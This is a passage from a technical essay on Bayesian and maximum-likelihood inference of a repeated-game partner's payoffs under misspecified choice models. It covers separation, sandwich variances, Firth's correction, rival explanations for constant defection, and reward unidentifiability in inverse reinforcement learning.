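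When the model is right and the record is long, the first two are nearly equal, so people easily treat them as the same thing. They differ for a partner that repeats its moves as described above and whose true precision is β = 2. Its payoff gap is 1.1, and it defects 90% of the time. An observer that assumes independent rounds and β = 1 gets the following results.

| Rounds | Posterior standard deviation | Actual spread over repeated runs | Error from assuming the wrong β |
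|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The only measure of uncertainty the observer can get from its own calculation is the posterior standard deviation. After 10,000 rounds, its 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.13 to 2.26, but the true gap is half the estimated size. More data has narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

Virk and colleagues produced this error in a simulation using random zero-sum games with ten actions per player. They recorded 10,000 observations from each game and repeated the experiment 50 times. The players' true temperature (one over the choice precision) was 2, and the true reward parameters formed a vector of length 1. Given the true temperature, a standard method had an average error of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across trials. Given a temperature of 1 instead, its average error rose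 to 0.50, but the standard deviation fell to 0.03. Assuming half the true temperature halves every estimate, which also halves the variation between estimates. Someone choosing between the two versions by how closely their results agreed across trials would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

Their own method, which estimates the temperature along with the rewards, had an error of 0.12, but they gave it the true length of the reward vector, which a real observer would not know. If that length is wrong, the method still recovers the relative sizes of the rewards, but the estimated temperature is off by the same factor as the length.

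An observer can include some of its doubt about the model in the posterior by considering more candidate models. If it allows any β from 0.5 to 2, a defection rate of 90% implies a reward gap between 1.1 and 4.4, however long the record is. This range reflects the observer's uncertainty much better than 2.2 plus or minus 0.07, but it still doesn't account for models the observer didn't consider.

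### When every candidate is wrong

Mathematicians have worked out how a posterior behaves when every candidate is wrong, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to rank the candidates. A candidate's divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to the probability the candidate gives it, averaged over the true distribution of observations. It is zero if the candidate gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise.

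Bayes' rule favours the candidate with the smallest divergence. Each round adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the log-odds between two candidates. Over many independent rounds, the average addition approaches the difference between the two divergences. The odds in favour of the closer candidate therefore grow exponentially, even if both candidates are wrong.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several points if the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any one of them. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and showed that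 exponential models, which include the softmax rule with known β, behave well under mild assumptions.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, as observations accumulate, the posterior comes to resemble a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which itself converges to the best-fitting value, the one with the smallest divergence. The result applies to independent observations from one fixed distribution. It requires a smooth model with finitely many parameters and a single best-fitting value, a prior with a continuous, positive density around that value, and a posterior that closes in on it at a rate of one over the square root of n. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, offer what they call a preliminary extension to observations that are independent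 but differently distributed, as they might be with a changing partner.

In the example game, the observer assumes β = 1 and, as before, gaps of 2 − 3w and 1 − 4w, where w is the weight the partner gives to the observer's points. The partner actually gives those points no weight, but its own payoffs differ from the table when the observer defects. It gets 0 instead of 1 if it also defects, and 2 instead of 0 if it cooperates. Its true gaps are 2 and −2, so it defects 88% of the time against cooperation and 12% of the time against defection, and no value of w gives both rates.

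If the observer cooperates at random in half the rounds, the best-fitting value is w = 0.47, even though the partner does not care about the observer at all (w = 0). After 100 rounds, the observed play will typically be trillions of times more likely under w = 0.47 than under w = 0, so the observer wrongly concludes that the partner cares about the observer almost half as much as about itself.

The best-fitting value also depends on how often the observer cooperates. It is 0.18 if the observer cooperates in 90% of rounds and 0.68 if it cooperates in 10%, because the fit is closest where most of the data lie. Two observers who cooperate at different rates could therefore watch the same partner for years and become certain of very different values.

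### What the sandwich variance repairs

The posterior may have the wrong width even as a description of uncertainty about the best-fitting value. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the observer estimates a mean by assuming normally distributed data with variance 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the posterior gathers around the correct mean, but a 95% interval contains it only about 49% of the time. Depending on the true variance, the coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

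The sandwich variance is the standard correction. Let V be the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, and let B be the average squared slope of the log-likelihood for single observations, measured from the data. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{V}\cdot B\cdot\frac{1}{V}.$$

The sandwich variance is named for the B between two copies of 1/V. If the model is right, B equals V and the formula reduces to 1/(nV), the posterior variance. If the model is wrong, the sandwich variance still measures how much the estimate would vary over repeated runs. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) showed that replacing the posterior with a normal distribution with this variance generally lowers the expected loss in large samples, but only for decisions about the best-fitting value.

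In the example with w, after 1,000 rounds split evenly at random, the posterior standard deviation is 0.019 and the sandwich estimate is 0.016. The corrected interval is therefore slightly narrower, but still centred on 0.47. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), which deals mainly with yes-or-no outcomes, objects that the method ignores bias and that the parameters are probably meaningless anyway if the model is badly wrong. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for using the sandwich in models of choice, since a wrong model usually makes the estimate converge to the wrong value.

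The ordinary sandwich estimator also fails to correct for dependence between rounds. For the partner that repeats its moves, it gives a standard error of 0.33, the same as the simple formula, when the true figure is 1.0. Stata's *Advantages of the robust variance estimator* explains that the method needs independent observations, or at least independent clusters of them. An observer with 50 matches could treat each match as a cluster. With one long match, it would have to cut the record into blocks and assume that moves in different blocks are nearly independent.

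Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* when a Bayesian should care about the best-fitting value. In the linear problems they study, a posterior for the true parameter concentrates on the best-fitting value only under priors that treat the model's error as negligible, and this result fails under small changes to those priors. They propose intervals centred on the best-fitting value that widen as the model fits worse. For a class of priors in which the model's errors have no preferred direction, these intervals contain the true value with the stated probability on average.

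Such intervals can only measure misfit that appears in the data. In the example with w, the misfit is large. At w = 0.47 the model predicts defection rates of 65% and 30%, but the actual rates are 88% and 12%, so an observer that compared them would see that something was wrong. A wrong β produces no such misfit when there is only one defection rate to explain.

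## How a partner that always defects is credited with a strong reward

Suppose the observer cooperates in every round and the partner defects in every round. The partner has the ordinary payoffs of the example game, so its payoff gap against a cooperator is 2. It also never makes a mistake. The observer knows neither fact. It assumes that the partner considers only the current round and chooses by a softmax rule with choice precision β = 1. The softmax rule is a conventional assumption. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the commonly used models of an expert and adopts it, while noting that other models of irrationality exist. Unless attributed to a named study, the numbers below are calculated from the example game, not taken from an experiment.

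### An infinite estimate

Under the observer's assumptions, a partner with gap g produces n defections in a row with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}\right)^n.$$

The probability of 100 defections in a row is about 3 in a million if the gap is 2, 51% if it is 5 and 99.5% if it is 10. A larger gap always makes the defections more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

Statisticians call this separation. Complete separation occurs when some weighted sum of the explanatory variables sorts the outcomes perfectly, for example if everyone over 25 in a medical study has an infection and nobody under 25 does. Albert and Anderson (1984) proved in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* that at least one estimate is infinite whenever the data separate, and that all of them are finite when the outcomes overlap. A record of only defections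 is the simplest case of separation. If the partner always defects against cooperation but varies its play against defection, only the gap against cooperation has an infinite estimate.

A program will usually print a finite estimate anyway. The standard algorithm raises the estimated gap by about 1 at each step and stops when the fit barely improves, so the printed value depends on the stopping rule. The printed standard error is no more meaningful, because it depends on the same rule. After 100 defections, the formula for the error in a payoff gap gives 15 if the program stops at a gap of 10, and 2,200 if it stops at 20.

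Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strengths of American professional basketball teams from 262 games, at a point in the season when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The software estimated Philadelphia's strength as −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17, with a standard error of 844.97, and printed no warning. Anyone who relied on that output would have found no evidence that the two teams differed.

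The trouble there is the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error and usually counts a ratio above about 2 as evidence that the true value is not zero. Hauck and Donner (1977), in *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypothesis in Logit Analysis*, showed that in models of this kind, once the estimate is far enough from zero, moving it further away makes the test statistic fall towards zero, because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. In their data, analysed again in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020), one group had 25 successes in 100 trials. The statistic for the difference between the groups rose as the other group's successes increased to 91 in 100, then fell as they increased further.

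For a single payoff gap with β = 1, the decline begins at an estimate of about 2.40, which corresponds to a defection rate of only 92%. Yee derives the same value for an equivalent case. The table compares the Wald ratio with the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is on the same scale but measures how much better the best-fitting gap explains the record than a gap of zero does.

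| Defections in 100 rounds | Wald ratio | Root of likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| 100 | close to 0 | 11.8 |

Yee shows that the likelihood-ratio test does not suffer from the effect. An observer that uses it will correctly conclude that the partner prefers to defect, but the test doesn't settle the size of the gap. To estimate the size without a standard error, the observer can keep only the gaps that would produce the record at least 5% of the time. This leaves gaps above 1.1 after 10 defections, above 3.5 after 100, and above 5.8 after 1,000. The observer has therefore excluded the true gap of 2 by round 100, without using a prior.

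### The same record with a prior

A Bayesian observer avoids an infinite estimate by starting with a prior that makes enormous gaps unlikely. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider several priors for the reward in each state, including a normal distribution, a uniform one between fixed bounds, and a constant one over all real numbers. If the observer put the constant prior on the gap, a record of pure defection would give no valid posterior, because all large gaps would have about the same weight and the total weight would be infinite.

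Suppose instead that the prior on the gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Before play the observer then gives a 95% chance to gaps between about −4 and 4. After n defections the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

$$-n\ln(1+e^{-g}) - \frac{g^2}{8}.$$

The first term favours large gaps and the second penalises them. The slope is zero at the peak, so $n/(1+e^g) = g/4$ there. The curvature at the peak gives an approximate standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)+1/4}$, where $p$ is the defection rate implied by that value of $g$.

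| Defections | Peak of posterior | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.07 | 0.5 to 4.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.86 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 5.0 to 7.9 |

The true gap of 2 lies inside the interval after 10 rounds but outside it after 100. The normal approximation is rough here because the posterior has a longer right tail, but it doesn't cause the error. Integrating the posterior numerically after 100 rounds gives an interval of about 3.2 to 6.8, which is further from the true gap than the approximate interval is.

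The estimate also never settles. Each tenfold increase in the length of the record adds about 2 to the value at the posterior's peak, while the standard deviation slowly shrinks. In the earlier examples of a wrong model, the posterior gathered around a best-fitting value, even if that value was false. Here no finite value fits best, so the estimated gap keeps growing and the observer becomes more confident in it.

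The observer overestimates the reward because of the choice precision it assumes. With β = 1, a partner with a gap g of 2 should cooperate by mistake in about 12 rounds out of 100. The observer sees no mistakes, and it can explain their absence only by raising its estimate of g. Actions identify only the product βg, so an observer that fixes β at 1 attributes any consistency due to a higher β to a larger g.

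Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that an irrational person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided the robot observing them models their irrationality correctly. If an observer knows that β = 1 and sees a partner slip in 12% of rounds, it can infer that the partner's gap is about 2. From a perfectly rational partner, which never slips, it could infer only that the gap is positive. The observer's error is to analyse the second partner's record as if that partner also chose with β = 1.

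This overestimate can keep the observer from ever making an offer that would work at once. The real partner would accept the earlier offer of 3 extra points for cooperating. But an observer that puts the gap at 4.5 points expects defecting to still be worth 1.5 points more after the offer, so it predicts that the partner will go on defecting 82% of the time.

### Bounded rewards and unknown precision

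An observer might know the limits on the partner's payoffs. If they all lie between 0 and 5, the gap must lie between −5 and 5, and the observer could start with a uniform prior over that range.

| Defections | Posterior mean | Gap exceeds this with 97.5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The bound keeps the estimate from being more than 3 too high. But the posterior concentrates near the bound, and the most probable gap is exactly 5 from the first defection on. After 100 rounds, the observer assigns a probability of less than one in a million to a gap of 2 or less. With a bound of 10, the same record would have produced a larger estimate. The concentration near the bound is at least a visible sign that the bound is determining the estimate.

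The estimate is much better if the observer treats β as unknown. Say it gives equal prior probability to β = 1 and to β = 10, which describes a partner that almost never errs unless the gap is tiny, and keeps the normal prior with standard deviation 2 for the gap. Averaged over that prior, 100 straight defections have a probability of 1.2% if β = 1 and 40% if β = 10, so the observer ends up 97% sure that β = 10. The posterior mean of the gap is 2.0, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.0. After 1,000 defections, the mean is still 2.1.

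The estimate agrees with the true gap only by luck. Once the observer believes the partner is precise, the defections show little more than that the gap is positive, and the estimated size comes from the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 6 instead of 2, the same 100 defections give a posterior mean of about 6. The real improvement is that the interval is wide and stays wide however long the partner defects.

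### When the observer assumes a patient partner

The inflation can be greater if the observer assumes that the partner plans ahead, and it can occur without assuming that the partner makes mistakes. Suppose the observer cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. It assumes that the partner knows this, never makes mistakes and has a discount factor δ of 0.9.

As against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) and permanent defection T + δP/(1 − δ). Defection is better only if

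$$\frac{T-R}{T-P} > \delta.$$

For the standard payoffs the left-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5, so a partner with δ = 0.9 ought to cooperate. When it defects instead, the observer has to revise its estimate of the payoffs. If the observer holds R at 3 and P at 1, the condition for defecting becomes T − 3 > 0.9(T − 1), which requires T to be above 21 instead of 5. The estimated gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, is then above 18, more than nine times the true gain of 2.

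The required value depends heavily on how patient the observer believes the partner to be.

| Assumed discount factor δ | T must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 201 |

The observer could also keep T at 5 and conclude that R is below 1.4, meaning that the partner hardly values mutual cooperation. Both readings satisfy the inequality, so an observer that reports a huge temptation has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to hold R fixed rather than T.

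A long record adds almost nothing to this inference. The observer defects in every round after the first, and any partner with P above S should then defect too, whatever its T. Only the first of 100 defections is therefore evidence about T, but it can be strong evidence. A softmax partner with the standard payoffs and β = 1 that compared the totals given earlier, 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting, would defect in the first round about once in nine million games.

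Whether defection implies a strong reward therefore depends on what the partner believed in that round. Defecting for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 if the observer keeps cooperating whatever happens. A partner with the ordinary payoffs and δ = 0.9 that puts the chance of retaliation at q expects 14q + 50(1 − q) from defecting, which is more than the 30 from cooperating whenever q is below about 0.56. Such a partner could defect without being greedy if it somewhat doubted a threat it had never seen carried out.

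### What else produces the same record

An observer that sees only defections should have at least six explanations in mind besides a strong reward for defecting.

The partner may be following a fixed script, like a program that returns "defect" whatever happens, in which case there is no payoff gap to estimate. In the model of *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), some players are committed to a strategy while the rest respond to incentives, and observers see a sample of their partner's past actions. When committed players are rare enough, each additional defection in the sample makes it more probable that the partner is one of them. The softmax observer can only count those defections as evidence of reward.

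In the main example, the partner defects because it exactly maximises ordinary payoffs. This explanation deserves a high prior probability whenever the observer cooperates unconditionally, because always defecting is then the best reply for every selfish partner, however patient. A partner that faces retaliation may still defect if it is impatient, which the standard payoffs justify whenever δ is below one half. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when equilibrium could not support cooperation in the laboratory, it declined to a low level as people gained experience. Ordinary payoffs can explain this decline without assuming that those people had an unusual taste for defecting.

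The partner may also expect the observer to defect, in which case it would get 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. This is a natural explanation if both players have been defecting, but a weak one after 100 rounds in which the observer cooperated, unless the partner ignores or cannot see what the observer does. Retaliation is also harder to argue after those 100 rounds, because the observer did not defect in any of them. The partner may still be punishing a defection from before the record began, or one that it wrongly thinks it saw.

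Finally, a spiteful partner gives the observer's points a negative weight w. Its gap against cooperation is 2 − 3w, so with w = −1 it is 5. This partner does have a strong reward for defecting, but it comes from the observer's loss. If a third party guaranteed the observer 3 points in every round, the spiteful partner's gap would drop to 2, while a partner that simply liked defecting would keep its gap of 5. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies how to separate what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. Even when the observer knows how altruistic each agent is, the agents' own rewards remain ambiguous unless the observer sees them in several groups.

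The explanations predict different responses to the offer of 3 extra points for cooperating. The table covers the case where the partner believes the offer and the points do not come out of the observer's score.

| Explanation for constant defection | Gap against cooperation | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for defecting | 4.5 | mostly defects |
| Fixed script | none | defects |
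| Exact maximisation of ordinary payoffs | 2 | cooperates |
| Expectation that the observer will defect | 2 | cooperates |
| Impatience | 2 | cooperates |
| Retaliation | any | depends on when it forgives |
| Spite (w = −1) | 5 | defects |

An observer that credits the partner with a strong reward ignores every explanation in the table except the first. This leads it to expect the wrong response in three of the other six cases.

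### Corrections and weak priors

Statisticians have good remedies for infinite estimates. In 1993 David Firth proposed adding half the logarithm of the information to the log-likelihood as a penalty. The information goes to zero as the estimate goes to infinity, so the penalty grows without limit. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the corrected estimate is always finite and that the correction pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. Firth wanted to reduce bias, which matters even when the estimates are finite. In *Estimating logit models with small samples*, Rainey and McCaskey (2021) point out that maximum-likelihood estimates in logit models are biased away from zero, and they recommend Firth's method.

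For a single payoff gap, the correction amounts to adding half a defection and half a cooperation to the record. After n defections and no cooperation, the estimate with β = 1 is

$$\hat g = \ln\frac{n+1/2}{1/2} = \ln(2n+1).$$

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) used a Bayesian method to much the same end in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*. They started from the general knowledge that a typical change in one variable rarely moves the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to raise a probability from 1% to 50%. They recommended a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In cross-validation on a collection of datasets, it predicted better than existing methods based on normal and Laplace priors.

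The table shows the results of using these remedies and the normal prior above for the always-defecting partner. For both priors, it lists the peak of the posterior.

| Defections | Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | Firth's correction | Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

All the estimates are finite, but they keep growing as the record of defections gets longer. These methods solve the problem they were designed for, in which the model is right but there is little data. A real softmax partner with β = 1 and a gap of 2 has a 28% chance of defecting 10 times in a row. Firth's correction then gives an estimate of 3.0 instead of infinity, which is much more useful. But the observer can't learn from the correction that the partner was never a softmax chooser with β = 1.

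After 100 defections, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% interval from 2.5 to 8.1, which still excludes the true gap. Kosmidis and Firth add that a finite record allows only finitely many estimates, so intervals of this kind always miss a true value that is extreme enough. With β = 1, no record of 100 rounds gives an interval that reaches a gap of 9.

With a Cauchy prior, the posterior also has no mean. The likelihood of a record of pure defection approaches 1 as the gap grows, so the posterior keeps the prior's heavy tail. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, proved that with independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a coefficient fails to exist exactly when its variable can separate the data by itself. They suggest priors with lighter tails, such as the normal. Gelman (2014) later wrote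 that the Cauchy prior he had recommended is too weak in general. A tighter prior would give a smaller estimate here. But a prior tight enough to keep the estimate near 2 after 1,000 defections would also make the observer underestimate a softmax partner whose gap really is 6.

### Putting the rival explanations into the model

A more direct remedy is to give some of the other explanations their own prior weights. Suppose the observer assigns 80% to a softmax partner with β = 1 and an unknown gap, using the normal prior with standard deviation 2 for the gap. The observer assigns 10% to an exact maximiser with the ordinary payoffs and the remaining 10% to a fixed script that always defects.

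The exact maximiser and the script are both certain to defect every time. For the softmax partner, the observer averages the probability of the record over all the gaps in its prior, which gives 11.5% for 10 defections, 1.2% for 100 and 0.04% for 1,000. After 100 defections, the weights on the softmax partner, the exact maximiser and the script are therefore proportional to 0.8 × 0.012, 0.1 × 1 and 0.1 × 1. Rescaling them to add up to one gives the third row of the table.

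| Defections | Softmax partner, unknown gap | Exact maximiser, gap 2 | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |

The observer strongly favoured the softmax model at first but has nearly abandoned it by round 100, and this changes its prediction about the offer of 3 points. The softmax model alone, averaged over its posterior, gives an 18% chance that the partner will cooperate in a given round after the offer. The mixture gives 49%, nearly all of it from the exact maximiser. The partner receives the points only if it cooperates, so an observer that thinks cooperation this likely has good reason to make the offer.

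In practice the observer should assume that the maximiser and the script make occasional mistakes, since otherwise a single cooperative move would rule out both. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) assumes a small error rate for an observer that weighs three candidate strategies with equal priors. With enough observations, the observer's inference approaches the right answer, because the candidates respond differently to some histories.

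The maximiser and the script, by contrast, remain equally probable however long the record is, because the record is exactly as likely under one as under the other. If the observer had given the script a prior of 1% instead of 10%, it would consider the maximiser ten times as probable as the script after any number of rounds. Their relative probability depends only on the priors, so the observer should base those on evidence from outside the game, such as how many of its previous partners were simple programs.

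*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves a related result for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a softmax follower responds. It judges an estimated reward by how much the leader would lose by acting on it. In some games, if the leader has seen the follower respond to only one fixed strategy, no method can guarantee a better than even chance of keeping this loss below a certain positive amount, even with unlimited data. An observer that cooperates in every round also sees its partner respond to only one fixed strategy.

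An observer can also estimate the partner's strategy without inferring its payoffs. The players in *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) start with a uniform prior over the opponent's probabilities of cooperating and update it after each round. With such a prior, after 100 defections against a cooperator, the estimated chance that the partner will cooperate next time is 1 in 102. This forecast is sensible whether the partner maximises its reward or follows a fixed script. The exaggeration arises only when an observer assumes a value for β to convert the forecast into a payoff gap.

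A mixture of candidate partner types can still fail if all of them are too erratic. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), an agent invests with a partner that may be a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or random, and may also be trusting, neutral or hostile. The least cooperative of these twelve combinations, a hostile exploiter, cooperates 10% of the time. The simulated partners follow these probabilities, so the agent's model is correct there. But if an agent used the same probabilities, assumed that its partner's combination was fixed, and gave all twelve equal priors, it would misjudge a partner that always defects. It would be 86% sure of a hostile exploiter after 10 defections and practically certain after 100, even though the probability of a hostile exploiter defecting 100 times in a row is only about 3 in 100,000.

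## Wrong assumptions about how the partner chooses

An observer that fixes β too low infers a larger payoff gap than an always-defecting partner really has. The observer may also be wrong to assume that the partner chooses by anything like a softmax rule, correctly understands what the observer wants, or has finished learning the game.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. Even an observer that knows everything the agent would do still has to split that behaviour into the two parts. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces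 the same behaviour. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They construct three extreme pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any behaviour. For the always-defecting partner, the first pair is a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero everywhere, which is the fixed script of the previous section. The second is a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The third is a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. This third partner hates defecting but always chooses the action it likes least. In the softmax rule it would have a negative β. Odds of e² to one fit β = −1 and a reward gap of −2 exactly as well as β = 1 and a gap of 2.

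Watching the partner in more games doesn't rule out this reversal. If the observer flips the sign of the rewards and also flips how the planner responds to them, the two changes cancel, and the predicted behavior is the same in every game.

The sensible pair isn't necessarily the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three extreme pairs add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs.

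Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than the extreme ones, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. This is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and it is weaker for simple partners, since "maximises the points in the table" is also a short description. Their other results depend on the programming language, and they concede that these results fail in a language built to give the sensible account a very short name.

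People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. They call them normative assumptions, and expect that a few of them, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer preferences. For the always-defecting partner, assuming that β is positive rules out the reversed reading, but not the reading in which the partner follows a fixed script.

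### Which errors are harmless

If the observer has to assume some model of how the partner chooses, they need to know how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far an agent may depart from the assumed model before the observer draws faulty conclusions about its reward. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward gives the same preferences between courses of action as the true reward, or at least the same best ones. In the softmax model, a wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number.

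Assuming the wrong discount factor can make an observer misjudge the partner's preferences. Suppose the observer threatens permanent retaliation, assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and holds the other payoffs fixed. To explain an immediate defection, it has to put T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, above 21. It then infers that the partner would rather take turns being exploited and exploiting, in that order, than cooperate steadily. The real partner has the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a discount factor of 0.2, and prefers steady cooperation. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the size of such errors and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large ones.

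But an error that is harmless in that sense can still mislead an observer that compares the partner's rewards with something outside the model. The observer that put the always-defecting partner's gap at 4.5 instead of 2 correctly inferred that the partner preferred to defect, but wrongly predicted that 3 extra points for cooperating would not change its choice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small biases in behaviour that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. However, they also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

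The example game illustrates both. If β = 1, a partner with a gap of 4.6 should defect 99% of the time. If some quirk makes it defect 99.99% of the time instead, its behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point, but the observer now estimates a gap of 9.2. The error grows without limit as the defection rate approaches 100%, so small errors in the model distort the estimate most when the partner always defects. If the rate stays between 10% and 90%, a change of one percentage point moves the estimate by at most about 0.11.

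In simulations, Chan and colleagues compared a robot that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumed a softmax rule with β = 10. The false assumption hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. The robot assumes the person has seen both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the farther one.

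More recent work mostly keeps the softmax rule and measures what happens when the assumed precision, β, is wrong. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a Bayesian method on simulated agents in grid worlds, with four levels of precision from random to optimal. When data were scarce, the method did best with β set below the agent's true precision, and overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. A low β makes each action weaker evidence, which keeps a learner from concluding too much from a few observations. In the always-defect example, a low β caused trouble because the observer had seen 100 identical actions and no longer needed that protection. With that much data, the assumed β mainly affects the size of the estimated gap.

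*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the agent to act on a reward slightly different from its true one, including when β is wrong. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the agent would, apart from sampling error. This guarantee is useful for copying an expert, but it doesn't cover agents that never vary their actions, because the theory depends on random variation to identify the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a more general warning that when the choice model is false, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

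### A partner with wrong beliefs

A partner can choose sensibly and still mislead the observer if it is mistaken about the observer. Suppose the partner dislikes exploiting a cooperator, so its T is 2 instead of 5, and its other payoffs are standard. Its gap is −1 against cooperation and 1 against defection, so it wants to match the observer's move. It plays the first round of many matches with β = 1 and expects the observer to defect 90% of the time. Its average gap is then 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and it defects in 69% of first rounds.

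If the observer always cooperates and assumes that the partner knows this, it infers a gap of 0.8 against cooperation. The true gap is −1, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The observer concludes that the partner likes exploiting cooperators, when the partner is only afraid of being exploited.

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) developed a method for this problem in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. What they call level-1 inference assumes that the players know each other's objectives and only the observer doesn't. In level-2 inference, each player has its own objective and its own estimate of everyone else's. Each player computes an equilibrium of the game it thinks it is in and plays its part in it. The observer combines these separately planned parts, compares the result with the observed play, and adjusts all the objectives and estimates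 to improve the fit.

The search is difficult because the fit can have several local optima. Khan and colleagues prove this with a small game in which two candidate sets of parameters have losses of 0.061 and 0.603. Halfway between them the loss is 0.404, above the average of 0.332, which could not happen if the loss were convex. An algorithm that improves its estimate step by step can therefore stop at a wrong explanation. Khan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the prediction error of level-1 inference, and the bound depends on how much the players' pictures of the game differ.

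One test of the method used two simulated cars on a two-lane road. Both drivers wanted the same lane, but each could be wrong about which lane the other wanted. Correct beliefs led to a smooth lane change, while large errors often led to a deadlock in which neither car moved over. An observer of the deadlock could easily conclude that both drivers wanted to stay where they were.

In the run described in detail, the level-2 method at first attributed the deadlock to each driver believing that the other was aiming for the middle of the road. This explanation fitted the behaviour but was false. Once the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly identified what the second driver actually believed about the first. The method's estimate of the first driver's belief never fully converged, because that belief no longer affected how either driver drove after the cars had separated.

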